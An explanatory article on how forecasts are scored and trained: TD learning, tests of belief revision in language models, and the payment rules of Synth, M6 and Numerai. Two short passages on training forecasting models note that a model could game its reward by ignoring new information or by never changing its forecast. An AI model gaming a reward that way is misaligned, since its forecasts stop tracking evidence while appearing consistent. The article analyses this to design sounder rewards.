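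A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two kinds of training. The changes after the first forecast are 0.1, 0.2 and, if the outcome is "yes", 0.2. Sutton's method weights them by 1, λ and λ². At λ = 0, only the first change counts, which is the simple TD method. At λ = 1, the changes add up to 0.5, the full distance from the first forecast to the outcome. At λ = 0.5, the weighted total is 0.25, so the correction is 0.025.

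A later forecast, like a market price, is a less noisy target than the outcome. If today's forecast is 50% and tomorrow's will be 40% or 60% with equal chance, tomorrow's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, against 50 for the outcome. If tomorrow's forecasts are correct on average, learning from them takes about one twenty-fifth as many examples for the same precision. Sutton tested this on random walks over five positions, where the learner estimates the chance that a walk will end on the right. With repeated passes over ten walks, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and outcome training the largest, because outcome training fitted the chance results of those ten walks. With a single pass, the best λ was about 0.3, since at λ = 0 information from the outcome moves back only one step per pass.

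Scoring a forecast against a reference forecast introduces the reference's bias, and here the reference is the model's own later forecast. A model that forecasts 50% on every date receives no correction until the outcome is known. Training must also hold the later forecast fixed as a target and adjust only the earlier one. If training rewarded the model just for keeping successive forecasts close together, the model could raise its reward by ignoring new information.

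Lee and colleagues propose using a later market price, or the model's own later forecast, to train earlier forecasts of world events. They think this would allow training on questions that have not resolved or will never resolve clearly, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. They expect a later price to be most useful when it is well calibrated and has moved close to 0 or 1. They support the proposal with simulations but give no results from a trained language model.

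Other recent work uses TD learning to predict whether a model will succeed at its task. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) trains a predictor to estimate an answer's final reward from a language model's internal state as the model generates the answer. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The predictor estimates the chance of success at each step, and the paper scores these estimates against the final result with the Brier score.

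On tasks absent from training, TD versions had lower Brier scores than their outcome-trained counterparts in 15 of 17 comparisons. In one comparison, the TD version scored 0.192 and the outcome-trained version 0.344, though many of the differences were much smaller. The TD versions also used squared error where the others used a log-type loss, so the training targets may not explain the whole gain. The two kinds of predictor did about equally well early in a task, and the TD versions did better only later, which gives little reason to expect that TD learning will mainly improve long-range forecasts.

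To keep a model from learning from its own errors, *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) splits the training scenes into two halves and fits a predictor to each. The targets for each half come from the predictor fitted to the other, so a lucky result that a predictor has memorized does not affect the targets for earlier steps of the same scene. A trainer could split forecasting questions the same way, provided that related questions stayed in the same half.

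### Checking revisions before the outcome

A series of forecasts can reveal mistakes before anyone knows the outcome. If a forecaster expects to say 70% tomorrow, it should say 70% today. Given what an honest forecaster already knows, its expected revision is therefore zero, a condition called the martingale property.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests this by regressing the change in a forecast on its starting value. The slope should be zero. A slope of 0.1 would mean that the average change is six percentage points higher for beliefs starting at 80% than for those starting at 20%. Language models generally had positive slopes across questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, paper reviews and debates about values, so their initial opinions tended to grow stronger. Larger slopes were associated with less accurate forecasts. However, the study measured changes within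 a single piece of reasoning rather than between dates, and it used another language model to judge how strongly each passage expressed a belief.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) finds that models often revise their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. If they make the rest of the adjustment on later dates, one revision will predict the next, and regressing each change on the previous one could detect this pattern.

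Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test whether forecasts move by the right amount. They measure movement by the squared change in the forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. If a forecast goes from p to r, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r).

For an honest forecaster, r equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives.

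In the game with two coin tosses, the chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that has disappeared.

In the earlier series, the forecast rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8 before resolution. Movement was 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and uncertainty fell by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. One series proves nothing, but if movement fell short of the drop in uncertainty by this much over hundreds of questions, that would suggest the forecaster reacts too little. A forecaster who goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and back to 0.5 has a movement of 0.50 and no fall in uncertainty, which suggests overreaction.

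Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20% on average, and people who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. In sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

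Language models need an extra precaution because their forecasts vary from one rollout to the next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to language-model agents, points out that noisy estimates of belief distort the results. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the apparent excess movement at every revision. Over three revisions it adds 0.06, about a quarter of the total movement expected from a starting forecast of 50%. The same noise lowers the slope in the regression test, because a forecast that is high by chance tends to fall next time. It can therefore hide a model's tendency to stay too close to its initial forecast. Averaging 16 rollouts on each date would cut the added movement to about 0.001 per revision.

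A model that starts afresh on each date may also find an important article on Monday and miss it on Tuesday, so that its forecast swings back even though nothing has happened. A notebook might reduce such swings even if it does not improve the average score.

A forecaster can pass these tests without being accurate. A model that forecasts 50% on every date passes the movement test until the question resolves, because neither its forecast nor its uncertainty changes. Rewarding models for passing would therefore favor forecasts that never change.

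## Forecasting the distribution of a price: the Synth network

Language models trained on news usually forecast events that either happen or don't, but a price can take many values, so a full forecast has to spread probability across them. Synth, a contest that began in early 2025, pays people to do this for Bitcoin, gold, oil, shares and other assets. Competitors submit 1,000 simulated paths that a price might take over the next hour or day. If 300 of the paths end at least 1% higher, the forecast probability of such a rise is 30%.

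Synth runs on Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services in its own cryptocurrency. On Bittensor, participants called miners compete, and others called validators score them. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), a Bittensor project has at most 256 participants. Miners receive 41% of the project's newly created tokens, validators another 41%, and the project's owner 18%.

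### One request

Suppose a validator requests forecasts of Bitcoin's price over the next 24 hours. Miners have one minute to return their paths, each giving a price for every five minutes of that period. The validator stores the paths until the 24 hours are over. It takes a day for a miner to receive a first score, but later scores are no less frequent because new requests keep going out during the wait.

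The validator then collects the actual prices and calculates the changes over intervals of 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 24 hours. It measures them in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so that changes in the price of a $90,000 bitcoin and a $200 share are on the same scale. It scores the simulated changes against each actual change with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and adds up the scores.

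Short intervals account for most of the total. A day contains 288 separate five-minute changes but only one 24-hour change. If the price follows a random walk with steady volatility and the intervals do not overlap, the five-minute changes contribute about 61% of the total, and the 24-hour change about 4%. A miner therefore needs a good estimate of how much the price will fluctuate over short intervals. Synth first recommended a random walk with fixed volatility as a baseline model. *Bitcoin's Volatility Hack* (2025) explains that miners significantly outperform this baseline by distinguishing calm periods from volatile ones.

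### Scoring a set of simulated changes

The CRPS takes the Brier score of F(z), the forecast probability that the change will be z or less, and adds up these scores over all thresholds z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where y is the actual change and 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a miner submits only four paths, with changes of −20, 0, 10 and 50 basis points, and the actual change is 10. For thresholds between −20 and 0, the forecast gives a 25% probability that the change will be below the threshold. It was not, so this range adds 0.25² × 20 = 1.25. Between 0 and 10, the forecast gives this a 50% probability and it again did not happen, which adds 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. Between 10 and 50, the forecast gives it a 75% probability and it did happen, so the error is 25 percentage points, which adds 0.25² × 40 = 2.5. The forecast is right about all other thresholds,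 so the CRPS is 6.25.

Synth uses an equivalent formula that needs no integral. For M simulated changes x₁, …, x_M,

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance between the simulated changes and the outcome, here (30 + 10 + 0 + 40)/4 = 20. The second is half the average distance between pairs of simulated changes, here 13.75. A single forecast of 0 is closer to the outcome than the four changes are on average, but it expresses no uncertainty, so its second term is zero and its CRPS is its absolute error of 10.

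This formula is slightly biased against spread. Four of the 16 pairs in the example match a change with itself, at a distance of zero. scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* describes a corrected version, called the fair CRPS, which averages only over pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

For the four changes it gives 20 − 18.33 = 1.67. This is an estimate of the score of the distribution that produced the four changes, whereas 6.25 is the score when the four changes are taken as the whole forecast.

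The bias matters to a forecaster who draws the changes at random. If the true distribution is normal, such a forecaster gets the best uncorrected score on average by drawing from a normal distribution that is too narrow.

| Number of random draws | Best standard deviation, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 63% |
| 12 | 85% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

Synth originally asked for 100 paths and has asked for 1,000 since November 2025, so the bias is now negligible. In a paid contest, miners can exploit the corrected version by choosing their paths instead of drawing them at random. With only two paths, a miner could put one price change far above any plausible outcome and the other far below. The corrected score would then always be zero, the best possible, though the forecast would be useless.

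Scoring each price change separately can also miss differences between forecasts of the whole hour's volatility. Suppose half of one miner's paths are calm throughout and half are volatile throughout, while a second miner mixes calm and volatile minutes within every path. Both forecasts can imply the same distribution for each one-minute change, and so earn the same scores on those changes, even though they imply different distributions for the volatility of the whole hour. To address this, according to CrunchDAO's *Synth*, a guide for people who build models for the contest, the network now also calculates the volatility of each path in the one-hour forecasts, both over the hour and over shorter blocks, and scores the results with the CRPS. The extra term usually makes up only 1% to 3% of the one-hour score.

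### Extreme moves

The log score is hard to apply to simulated paths. A set of 1,000 values has no probability density, so the validator would first have to assume a shape for the distribution between and beyond them. The CRPS needs no such assumption. The two scores also treat extreme moves very differently. Suppose changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 basis points.

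| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log score, relative to the honest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.0 | −0.81 |
| 100 | 56.4 | 0 |
| 200 | 65.6 | −0.32 |

Under both rules, a miner can expect the best score from an honest forecast. But the CRPS penalizes doubling the standard deviation twice as much as halving it, while the log score penalizes halving it more. A miner who is unsure about volatility should therefore give a narrower forecast under the CRPS than under the log score.

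Bitcoin rose about 11.6% in three hours on March 2, 2025, after the US president announced that a planned strategic reserve would include it, according to *Synth Subnet* (2025), a weekly commentary from Mode, the blockchain project that launched Synth. A normal forecast centered on zero with a standard deviation of 100 basis points would have had a CRPS of 1,104 for that change. Doubling the standard deviation would have reduced the CRPS by 56 points, enough to offset the wider forecast's extra loss on about six ordinary changes. Under the log score, the wider forecast would have gained about 50 nats, enough to offset its extra loss on about 156.

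The CRPS therefore keeps one shock from dominating a miner's record, but it gives miners little reason to get rare events right. An operator who cares about rare events could use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives some thresholds more weight than others. *Weighted scoring rules*, from scoringrules, covers several versions.

### From scores to payments

The validator now has one total per miner for the request. It reduces the worst 10% of totals to the 90th percentile and assigns the same value to miners who answered late or in the wrong format. It then subtracts the best total from each miner's total, so the best miner's score is zero.

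Next it averages each miner's scores over the past ten days. Each asset has a fixed weight, such as 3.44 for the S&P 500 token, 1 for Bitcoin and 0.48 for the cryptocurrency HYPE. The weights appear to offset differences in volatility, since a calm asset produces smaller CRPS differences than a volatile one. The one-hour and 24-hour forecasts have separate rankings, and each determines half of the payments. If L is a miner's average, lower being better, then

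miner's share = e^(−0.1L) / sum of e^(−0.1L) over all miners.

Three miners with averages of 10, 15 and 30 would receive 57%, 35% and 8%. A miner's payment falls by about half for every seven points added to its average.

### Whether honesty still pays

The CRPS is strictly proper, but several steps convert it into the tokens that miners earn. Subtracting the best total leaves the miners' shares unchanged when all their averages cover the same requests, because it lowers every average by the same amount and so multiplies every exponential by the same factor. If the averages cover different requests, the subtraction makes them fairer by removing much of the difference between calm and volatile days.

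The cap on bad scores can reward miners for leaving out unlikely price jumps. Suppose all miners know that a price has a 10% chance of jumping 300 basis points and will otherwise stay put. An honest miner lets 100 of the 1,000 paths jump. For this single change, the CRPS is 3 if the price stays put and 243 if it jumps, for an average of 27. Leaving out the jump gives 0 or 300, for an average of 30, so without a cap the honest forecast scores better on average. But if fewer than a tenth of the miners leave out the jump, the 90th percentile after a jump is 243, and the cap reduces their 300 to 243. They then score better than the honest miners when the price stays put and the same when it jumps. If more than a tenth leave out the jump, the cap rises to 300 and the advantage disappears.

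In practice the cap applies to the total score for a request, not to a single change, so its effect is less clear. It still protects a miner who neglects rare events if most others do not. The cap also keeps one technical failure from ruining ten days of work, and because a missing answer gets the capped score, miners have no reason to skip difficult requests. CrunchDAO reports that a missed round now counts as the 95th percentile. If the cap has also moved to that level, only half as many miners can benefit from it at once.

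The exponential formula also rewards risk. Suppose a steady strategy always produces an average score of 10, where lower is better, and a risky one produces 4 or 18 with equal chance. The risky strategy is worse on average, at 11, but a miner with a small share of the total earns about 14% more from it, because the extra payment at 4 exceeds the loss at 18. Prizes based only on rank can reward risk even more strongly. Averaging over ten days reduces the variation, but by less than it would if the forecasts were independent. Hourly requests for one asset would give 240 forecasts in ten days, but consecutive 24-hour forecasts have 23 hours in common.

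Paying miners by relative standing also makes it profitable to enter copies of a miner. An operator whose miner earns 5% of the payments can enter an identical one and earn about 9.5% from the two together, minus the cost of running the second. Hyatt, Ross and Shi (2025) wrote in the contest's white paper, *Synth Subnet*, that they expected the scoring to deter copying by spreading rewards thinly among similar miners. The scoring does limit what each copy earns, but an operator who owns all the copies still gains.

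TAO Daily's *Synth's Weighted Metamodel Turns Model Diversity into Smarter and More Reliable Forecasting* reports that Synth's own research later found groups of ten or more miners with nearly identical forecasts, often under the same operator. A few operators received much of the reward. Synth had been giving the top miners equal weight in the combined forecast it offers traders, which understated the risk of extreme price moves. It now weights miners by how well they forecast volatility and by how much their forecasts add to the others. In tests on past data, this reduced the error by about 1.2% for 24-hour forecasts and 13.1% for shorter ones. However, the published payment formula contains no such adjustment, so submitting near-identical forecasts can still be profitable.

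### A steeper reward curve

The original payment rules applied the exponential to each request separately. A miner's score on a request was e^(−β·CRPS) divided by the sum of this quantity over all miners, with β = 0.001. Validators averaged these scores over 30 days, giving recent ones more weight, and squared the average. Hyatt and colleagues aimed to give about 60% of the rewards to the top four miners.

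The scores were much more even than that. An earlier version of Mode's *Synth Subnet* put most scores for a single request at or below 0.01. In late February 2025 the operators changed the scoring, mainly in response to feedback that the reward curve was "too flat" and reduced competition. Mode gives the new β as 0.005. For a miner whose CRPS on a request was 200 points better than a rival's, the change raised the score advantage on that request from 22% to 172%.

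That week two miners reached scores of about 0.4 on single requests, and three new miners replaced the three leaders. Mode took this as a sign that competition was driving miners to improve. It may also have been luck, because Bitcoin fell from about $96,000 to $78,000 and recovered within the week, and different miners did best in short, isolated episodes. With a steeper curve, the top miners earn more whether they got there by skill or by luck.

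The current rules average first and apply the exponential afterward, so averaging dilutes one exceptionally good result before the exponential can magnify it. Under the old order, such a result could lift a miner's average for weeks. Even the best miners are far from winning every request. CrunchDAO puts Synth's top miners at about 0.4 for one-hour forecasts and 0.5 to 0.6 for 24-hour ones, on a scale where 1 means being the best miner every time.

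### Training a model that gives one number at a time

The sample form of the CRPS can also train a language model that states only a single number in each rollout. The usual reward for such a model is the negative squared error. If the outcome is uncertain, the best answer under squared error is the average outcome, so training pushes all rollouts toward the same number and the model loses its ability to express uncertainty. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, treat the rollouts as a sample from the model's forecast distribution and score them together. Each rollout's reward is the improvement it brings to the group:

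reward for rollout k = CRPS of the group without k − CRPS of the whole group.

In their example the correct value is 5 and three rollouts answer 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the whole group is 0.89.

| Answer | Squared-error reward | CRPS without this answer | Leave-one-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1.00 | +0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.25 | +0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 1.25 | +0.36 |

Squared error ranks 8 last. The leave-one-out reward ranks 8 level with 4, because without 8 all the answers would lie below the correct value. The answer 3 earns less because 4 is also below the correct value and closer to it.

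Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and 12 rollouts per question to predict how long programs run, how much memory they use, and several properties of molecules. They compared this method with training on squared error and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the recorded numbers as text.

| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared error | Leave-one-out CRPS |
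|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, running time | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation, memory use | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Error, energy of dissolving in water | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Error, solubility in fat | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |
| Coverage error of 90% intervals | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The last row shows how far the share of correct values inside the model's 90% intervals was from 90%, averaged over five datasets, after the intervals' widths were adjusted in the same way for all three methods. Squared error did worst, as expected if it makes the rollouts too similar. The gains in accuracy are smaller but consistent. They may come from errors cancelling out, because the final prediction is an average of 32 samples and rollouts fell on both sides of the correct value more often with the new reward (in 53.6% of cases instead of 37.7%). Adding a bonus for variance to the squared-error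 reward did not work as well, helping slightly on one of two tasks and not on the other.

Supervised fine-tuning had a better CRPS than training with the new reward on running times, and a specialized model that uses the three-dimensional structure of molecules was more accurate on all three molecular tasks.

The running times and molecular properties are also fixed quantities, so a perfect model would give the same correct answer in every rollout. A future price stays uncertain however good the model is, so the small-sample bias matters more. Park and colleagues note that the CRPS is proper for a full distribution, but this does not guarantee a proper reward for a finite group of rollouts. By the earlier calculation for normal distributions, training with 12 rollouts would favor a standard deviation about 15% too small. The corrected CRPS would remove this bias. The trick with two extreme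 values would not work here, because the model samples each rollout independently and cannot deliberately make one high and another low.

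## Ranking stocks a month ahead: the M6 competition and Numerai

Synth's miners mainly estimate how much a price will fluctuate, which is not enough for a trader to decide what to buy. Entrants in the M6 competition instead forecast which assets would do better than others. The competition ran for twelve four-week periods from March 2022 and offered $300,000 in prizes, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023). The assets were 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets such as shares, bonds or gold and trade like a single share.

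Every four weeks, each team gave the probability that each asset's return would land in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the second fifth, and so on up to the highest. Each team also submitted a portfolio, which could include short positions (bets that an asset will fall). If a team missed a deadline, its previous submission stood. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, only 26 sent a new submission every time.

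### Scoring a forecast of rank

M6 used the ranked probability score (RPS). Number the fifths from 1 (worst returns) to 5 (best). Let F(j) be the forecast probability that an asset lands in fifth j or lower, and let Q(j) be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Then

RPS = (1/5) × sum of (Q(j) − F(j))² for j = 1 to 5.

A lower loss is better. A uniform forecast, with 20% on each fifth, has cumulative probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the asset lands in the second fifth, the values of Q are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the loss is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0)/5 = 0.12.

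| Fifth in which the asset lands | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the uniform forecast | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A team that submits the uniform forecast for every asset scores an average of 0.16 each month whatever the markets do, because exactly 20 assets always land in each fifth. This makes the uniform forecast an unusually clean benchmark.

The RPS uses cumulative probabilities because the categories are ordered, so some wrong answers are closer than others. Suppose one team is certain that a stock will finish in the second-highest fifth, another is certain that it will finish in the lowest, and it finishes in the highest. A Brier score summed over the five categories would be 2 for both teams. The RPS is 0.2 for the first team and 0.8 for the second, because the first is wrong about one cumulative probability and the second about four.

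Each cumulative probability is a forecast for a yes-or-no question, "Will the asset land in fifth j or lower?", and the RPS is the average Brier score over these questions. It is therefore strictly proper, as Vilar (2024) also shows by differentiation in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*. Vilar calculates that the RPS would have penalized false certainty in M6 with a score of 0.24 for a team that was certain of the middle fifth for every asset, and an average of 0.32 for one that picked a fifth at random each time with full certainty.

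### Few teams beat the uniform forecast

Only 38 of the 163 teams scored better over the year than the uniform forecast, which scores 0.16, and only three did so in all twelve periods. Another 25 teams submitted the uniform forecast. The best score was 0.1565, 2.2% better than the uniform forecast. The median was 0.162 and the mean 0.179, so some teams did far worse than that forecast.

Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Makridakis and colleagues found that even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident. When these teams gave an asset more than a 30% chance of finishing in a given fifth of the ranking, it finished there less often than they forecast, and the gap widened as the forecast probability rose.

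Most of the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts scored worse than the uniform forecast, but the average of all their forecasts scored better than it. Averaging pulls extreme probabilities back toward 20% unless the teams agree on them, which corrects some of the overconfidence. Averages of only the best teams' forecasts beat the winner, but nobody could have known beforehand which teams would be best.

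### Accuracy that does not show what to buy

M6 judged portfolios by their information ratio, which is a portfolio's return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Across the 138 teams, forecast accuracy and the information ratio were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Only 11 of the 163 teams beat both the uniform forecast and the benchmark portfolio, which held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

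Part of the explanation is what the accurate teams knew. Vilar came eighth in forecasting, with a score of 0.1573, by averaging how often stocks, funds and each asset had landed in each fifth in the past. The improvement came mostly because stocks are more volatile than funds and so land more often in both the top and the bottom fifth.

| Asset | Chance of each fifth, worst to best | Uniform forecast's expected loss | Correct forecast's expected loss |
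|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile stock | 30%, 15%, 10%, 15%, 30% | 0.188 | 0.183 |
| Steady fund | 10%, 25%, 30%, 25%, 10% | 0.132 | 0.127 |

If half of the assets were like the stock and half like the fund, the correct forecasts would score 0.155, better than the M6 winner. But they would give no reason to buy or short anything, because the average rank of both assets is in the middle fifth.

Many teams also made little use of their forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues compared each team's probabilities with its portfolio and found no real connection for 42 teams, while 16 tended to bet against their own forecasts. They then used a standard risk model to build new portfolios from the submitted forecasts. For the ten most accurate teams, the new portfolios raised the average information ratio from 0.23 to 0.87, though the median rose only from 0.37 to 0.50.

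They also sorted all submissions by how well the forecasts had matched later returns. In the best fifth, the new portfolios raised the median ratio from 2.5 to 3.3. In the worst fifth, they lowered it from −1.4 to −3.2, because they followed bad forecasts more closely than the teams had. Good forecasts of direction can therefore be worth money, but an investor would have had to know in advance which forecasts to follow.

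### What prizes for rank reward

M6 gave prizes to the top three each quarter and the top five over the year, for forecasts, portfolios and the two combined. More than half of the prize money was for quarterly results. Finishing 20th pays the same as finishing last, so a team that is unlikely to win with its honest forecast has little to lose by gambling on a riskier one.

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that a share has a 70% chance of rising, and the one with the best Brier score on this question wins a prize, split equally in a tie. If all ten say 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one says 100% instead, that forecaster wins the whole prize whenever the share rises, and so gets 70% of it on average, even though the exaggeration raises the expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.30. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but awarding a prize for the best score can reward exaggeration.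 With more questions, exaggerating is less likely to succeed, but in a large field someone who exaggerates may still have a lucky run.

*M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) works out how to exploit this in the portfolio contest. Most M6 teams bet mainly on rising prices, so their results tended to rise and fall together, and a team that wanted to finish first had to differ from them. Staněk calculated the mix of long and short positions that would maximize the chance of first place. Under this strategy, a team starts with mostly short positions. If it gets ahead, it should switch to mostly long ones, so that it gains when its pursuers do. If it is far behind near the end, it should go short again.

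Staněk simulated contests in which 162 rivals chose their positions at random, with a slight preference for long ones.

| Strategy of the remaining team | Average information ratio | Chance of first place | Chance of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, like its rivals | 2.96 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Equal long positions in every asset | 6.37 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 14.6% |
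| Positions chosen to finish first | −6.78 | 1.9% | 8.8% |

The strategy for finishing first loses money on average, but it wins more often than a team with real predictive ability. It also finishes near the bottom far more often than its rivals. When Staněk resampled the M6 returns and portfolios, the strategy had a 5.9% chance of finishing first, compared with 0.6% for a typical team. Its average ratio in that test was no lower than its rivals', but an average over only twelve periods is unreliable.

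The real results fit this pattern. Teams with a below-median share of long positions took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year, and they were also unusually common at the bottom of the rankings. This does not prove that they were gambling for rank, since they may have had other reasons to go short. The winners' high ratios do not prove skill either, because Staněk found the results compatible with all teams having the same expected ratio (p = 0.926).

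*Benchmarking M6 competitors*, by Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2025), also finds that skill is hard to identify from recent results. It contrasts the contestants' incentives with those of professional investors, who want to earn fees over many years and so have more to lose from a disastrous quarter.

### Paying for scores instead of places

A sponsor can keep honest forecasting optimal by paying each participant a fixed sum plus a multiple of the difference between their score and the others' average. Participants cannot change the others' average, so they maximize their expected earnings by maximizing their own expected score. The differences add up to zero across participants, so the sponsor knows the total cost in advance. This works if participants care about their expected earnings and not about risk, and if nobody can collect the fixed sum several times by entering under different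 names. The score must also be bounded, or the worst forecasters will owe the sponsor money.

If there is only one prize, the sponsor can award it by lottery. With n participants and scores scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is better, each person's chance of winning is

(1 + own score − average of the others' scores) / n.

In the example with ten forecasters, reporting 70% gives a 10% chance of winning, and reporting 100% reduces it to 9.1%. A participant who wants the prize should therefore be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. But skill barely affects who wins. If M6 had used this lottery with 1 − RPS as the score, its best forecaster would have had a 0.63% chance of winning, compared with about 0.61% for an average team.

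Holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries favors skill more strongly. But the usual argument that this keeps forecasters honest requires the questions to be independent. M6's were not, because one asset can enter the top fifth only if another drops out.

### Numerai's score for accuracy

Numerai, a hedge fund, pays outside data scientists according to their scores rather than their places in a ranking. They give each stock on a list a numerical rating, and the fund averages the ratings into a combined model that it uses for trading. According to Numerai's *Definitions*, the fund measures each stock's later return, removes the part explained by well-known market factors, and converts the rest into a target value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which it compares with the ratings. Half of the stocks get 0.5, 5% get 0, and 5% get 1.

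Numerai's *Correlation (CORR)* gives the steps of the first score:

1. Rank the ratings and convert each rank to a percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution, such as 1.28 for the 90th.
3. Subtract the average from the targets so that they center on zero.
4. Raise the size of every number on both sides to the power 1.5, keeping its sign, which gives more weight to extreme values.
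5. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sides.

Suppose there are only five stocks, one with each target value. The next table shows how mistakes near the top of the ranking affect the score.

| Order of the ratings | CORR | Ordinary rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Completely right | 0.996 | 1 |
| Second and third stocks swapped | 0.954 | 0.9 |
| First and second stocks swapped | 0.779 | 0.9 |

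Ordinary rank correlation penalizes both swaps equally, but CORR penalizes the swap at the top about five times as much. Numerai's reason is that hedge funds tend to trade only the stocks with the highest and lowest predicted returns.

Only the order of the ratings affects CORR. Ratings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 get the same score as 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. The ratings therefore do not need to be calibrated, and overconfidence does not lower the score if the order is right. Numerai also converts each submission to normally distributed values by rank before combining the submissions, which discards the original spacing.

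A proper score rewards a forecaster for describing the whole range of possible outcomes, while CORR rewards only telling better stocks from worse ones. The best ranking under CORR orders stocks by their expected target value, after the adjustment for extremes. A volatile stock equally likely to do very well or very badly therefore belongs in the middle, alongside a stock that hardly moves. The knowledge of volatility that earned Vilar eighth place in M6 would not improve a CORR score.

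### Paying for what others have missed

The second score, described in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, measures what a submission adds to the combined model. Numerai converts both to normal values by rank. It then subtracts from the submission the part that the combined model could predict, and calculates the covariance of the remainder with the target. Let r be the submission's correlation with the target, R the combined model's correlation with the target, and ρ the correlation between the submission and the combined model. Then

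MMC = (r − ρR) × standard deviation of the target.

The five target values, in the proportions given above, have a standard deviation of about 0.22. Suppose the combined model's correlation with the target is 0.030.

| Submission | Correlation with target | Correlation with combined model | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the combined model | 0.030 | 1 | 0 |
| Near copy | 0.028 | 0.95 | −0.0001 |
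| Original but weak | 0.010 | 0.10 | +0.0016 |

The near copy is almost three times as accurate as the original submission, but it adds nothing to what the fund already has. A proper score depends only on a participant's own forecast and the outcome, so it cannot reward originality in this way.

From August to November 2026, Numerai paid 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC. The larger multiplier on MMC mostly offsets its smaller scale. If CORR were an ordinary correlation, the near copy would earn 8.2% on its stake and the original submission 5.3%, so accuracy still matters a lot.

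However, a participant who can guess the combined model earns more by playing down whatever it already contains than by submitting their most accurate ratings. With these multipliers, pay is highest when the shared part gets a little under half the weight it would have in the participant's honest ratings, relative to the rest. This suits the fund, which already has the shared part from everybody else, but it gives participants a reason not to report what they believe.

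### Stakes

To earn money, participants must lock up some of Numerai's cryptocurrency, NMR, as a stake on each submission. They earn a fraction of the stake equal to the weighted score, or lose that fraction if the score is negative. Numerai destroys the tokens they lose. It also scores submissions without a stake, but gives them no weight in the combined model. Numerai's *Staking* explains that even a random submission sometimes scores well by luck, so the fund wants evidence that participants believe in their own submissions. Participants can also use the size of the stake to express their overall confidence, which they cannot do through the ratings.

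Numerai's payment rises linearly with the score between the limits on gains and losses, so participants gain nothing by gambling on a high rank. Entering copies does not help either, because each copy needs its own stake. In Synth, by contrast, an operator could nearly double its income by running a second identical miner.

### From 20 days to 60

With round 1343, on August 28, 2026, Numerai began scoring ratings on 60 trading days of returns instead of 20, as it confirmed in its monthly newsletter. Round 1393, which opened on November 6, kept the 60 days but changed the scores, according to Numerai's *Scoring*. The payment is now 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC. NCORR and NMMC are versions of the same two scores with a new target, calculated after removing the part of the ratings that a set of known stock characteristics explains. A participant can no longer earn much just by favoring a type of stock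 that is doing well.

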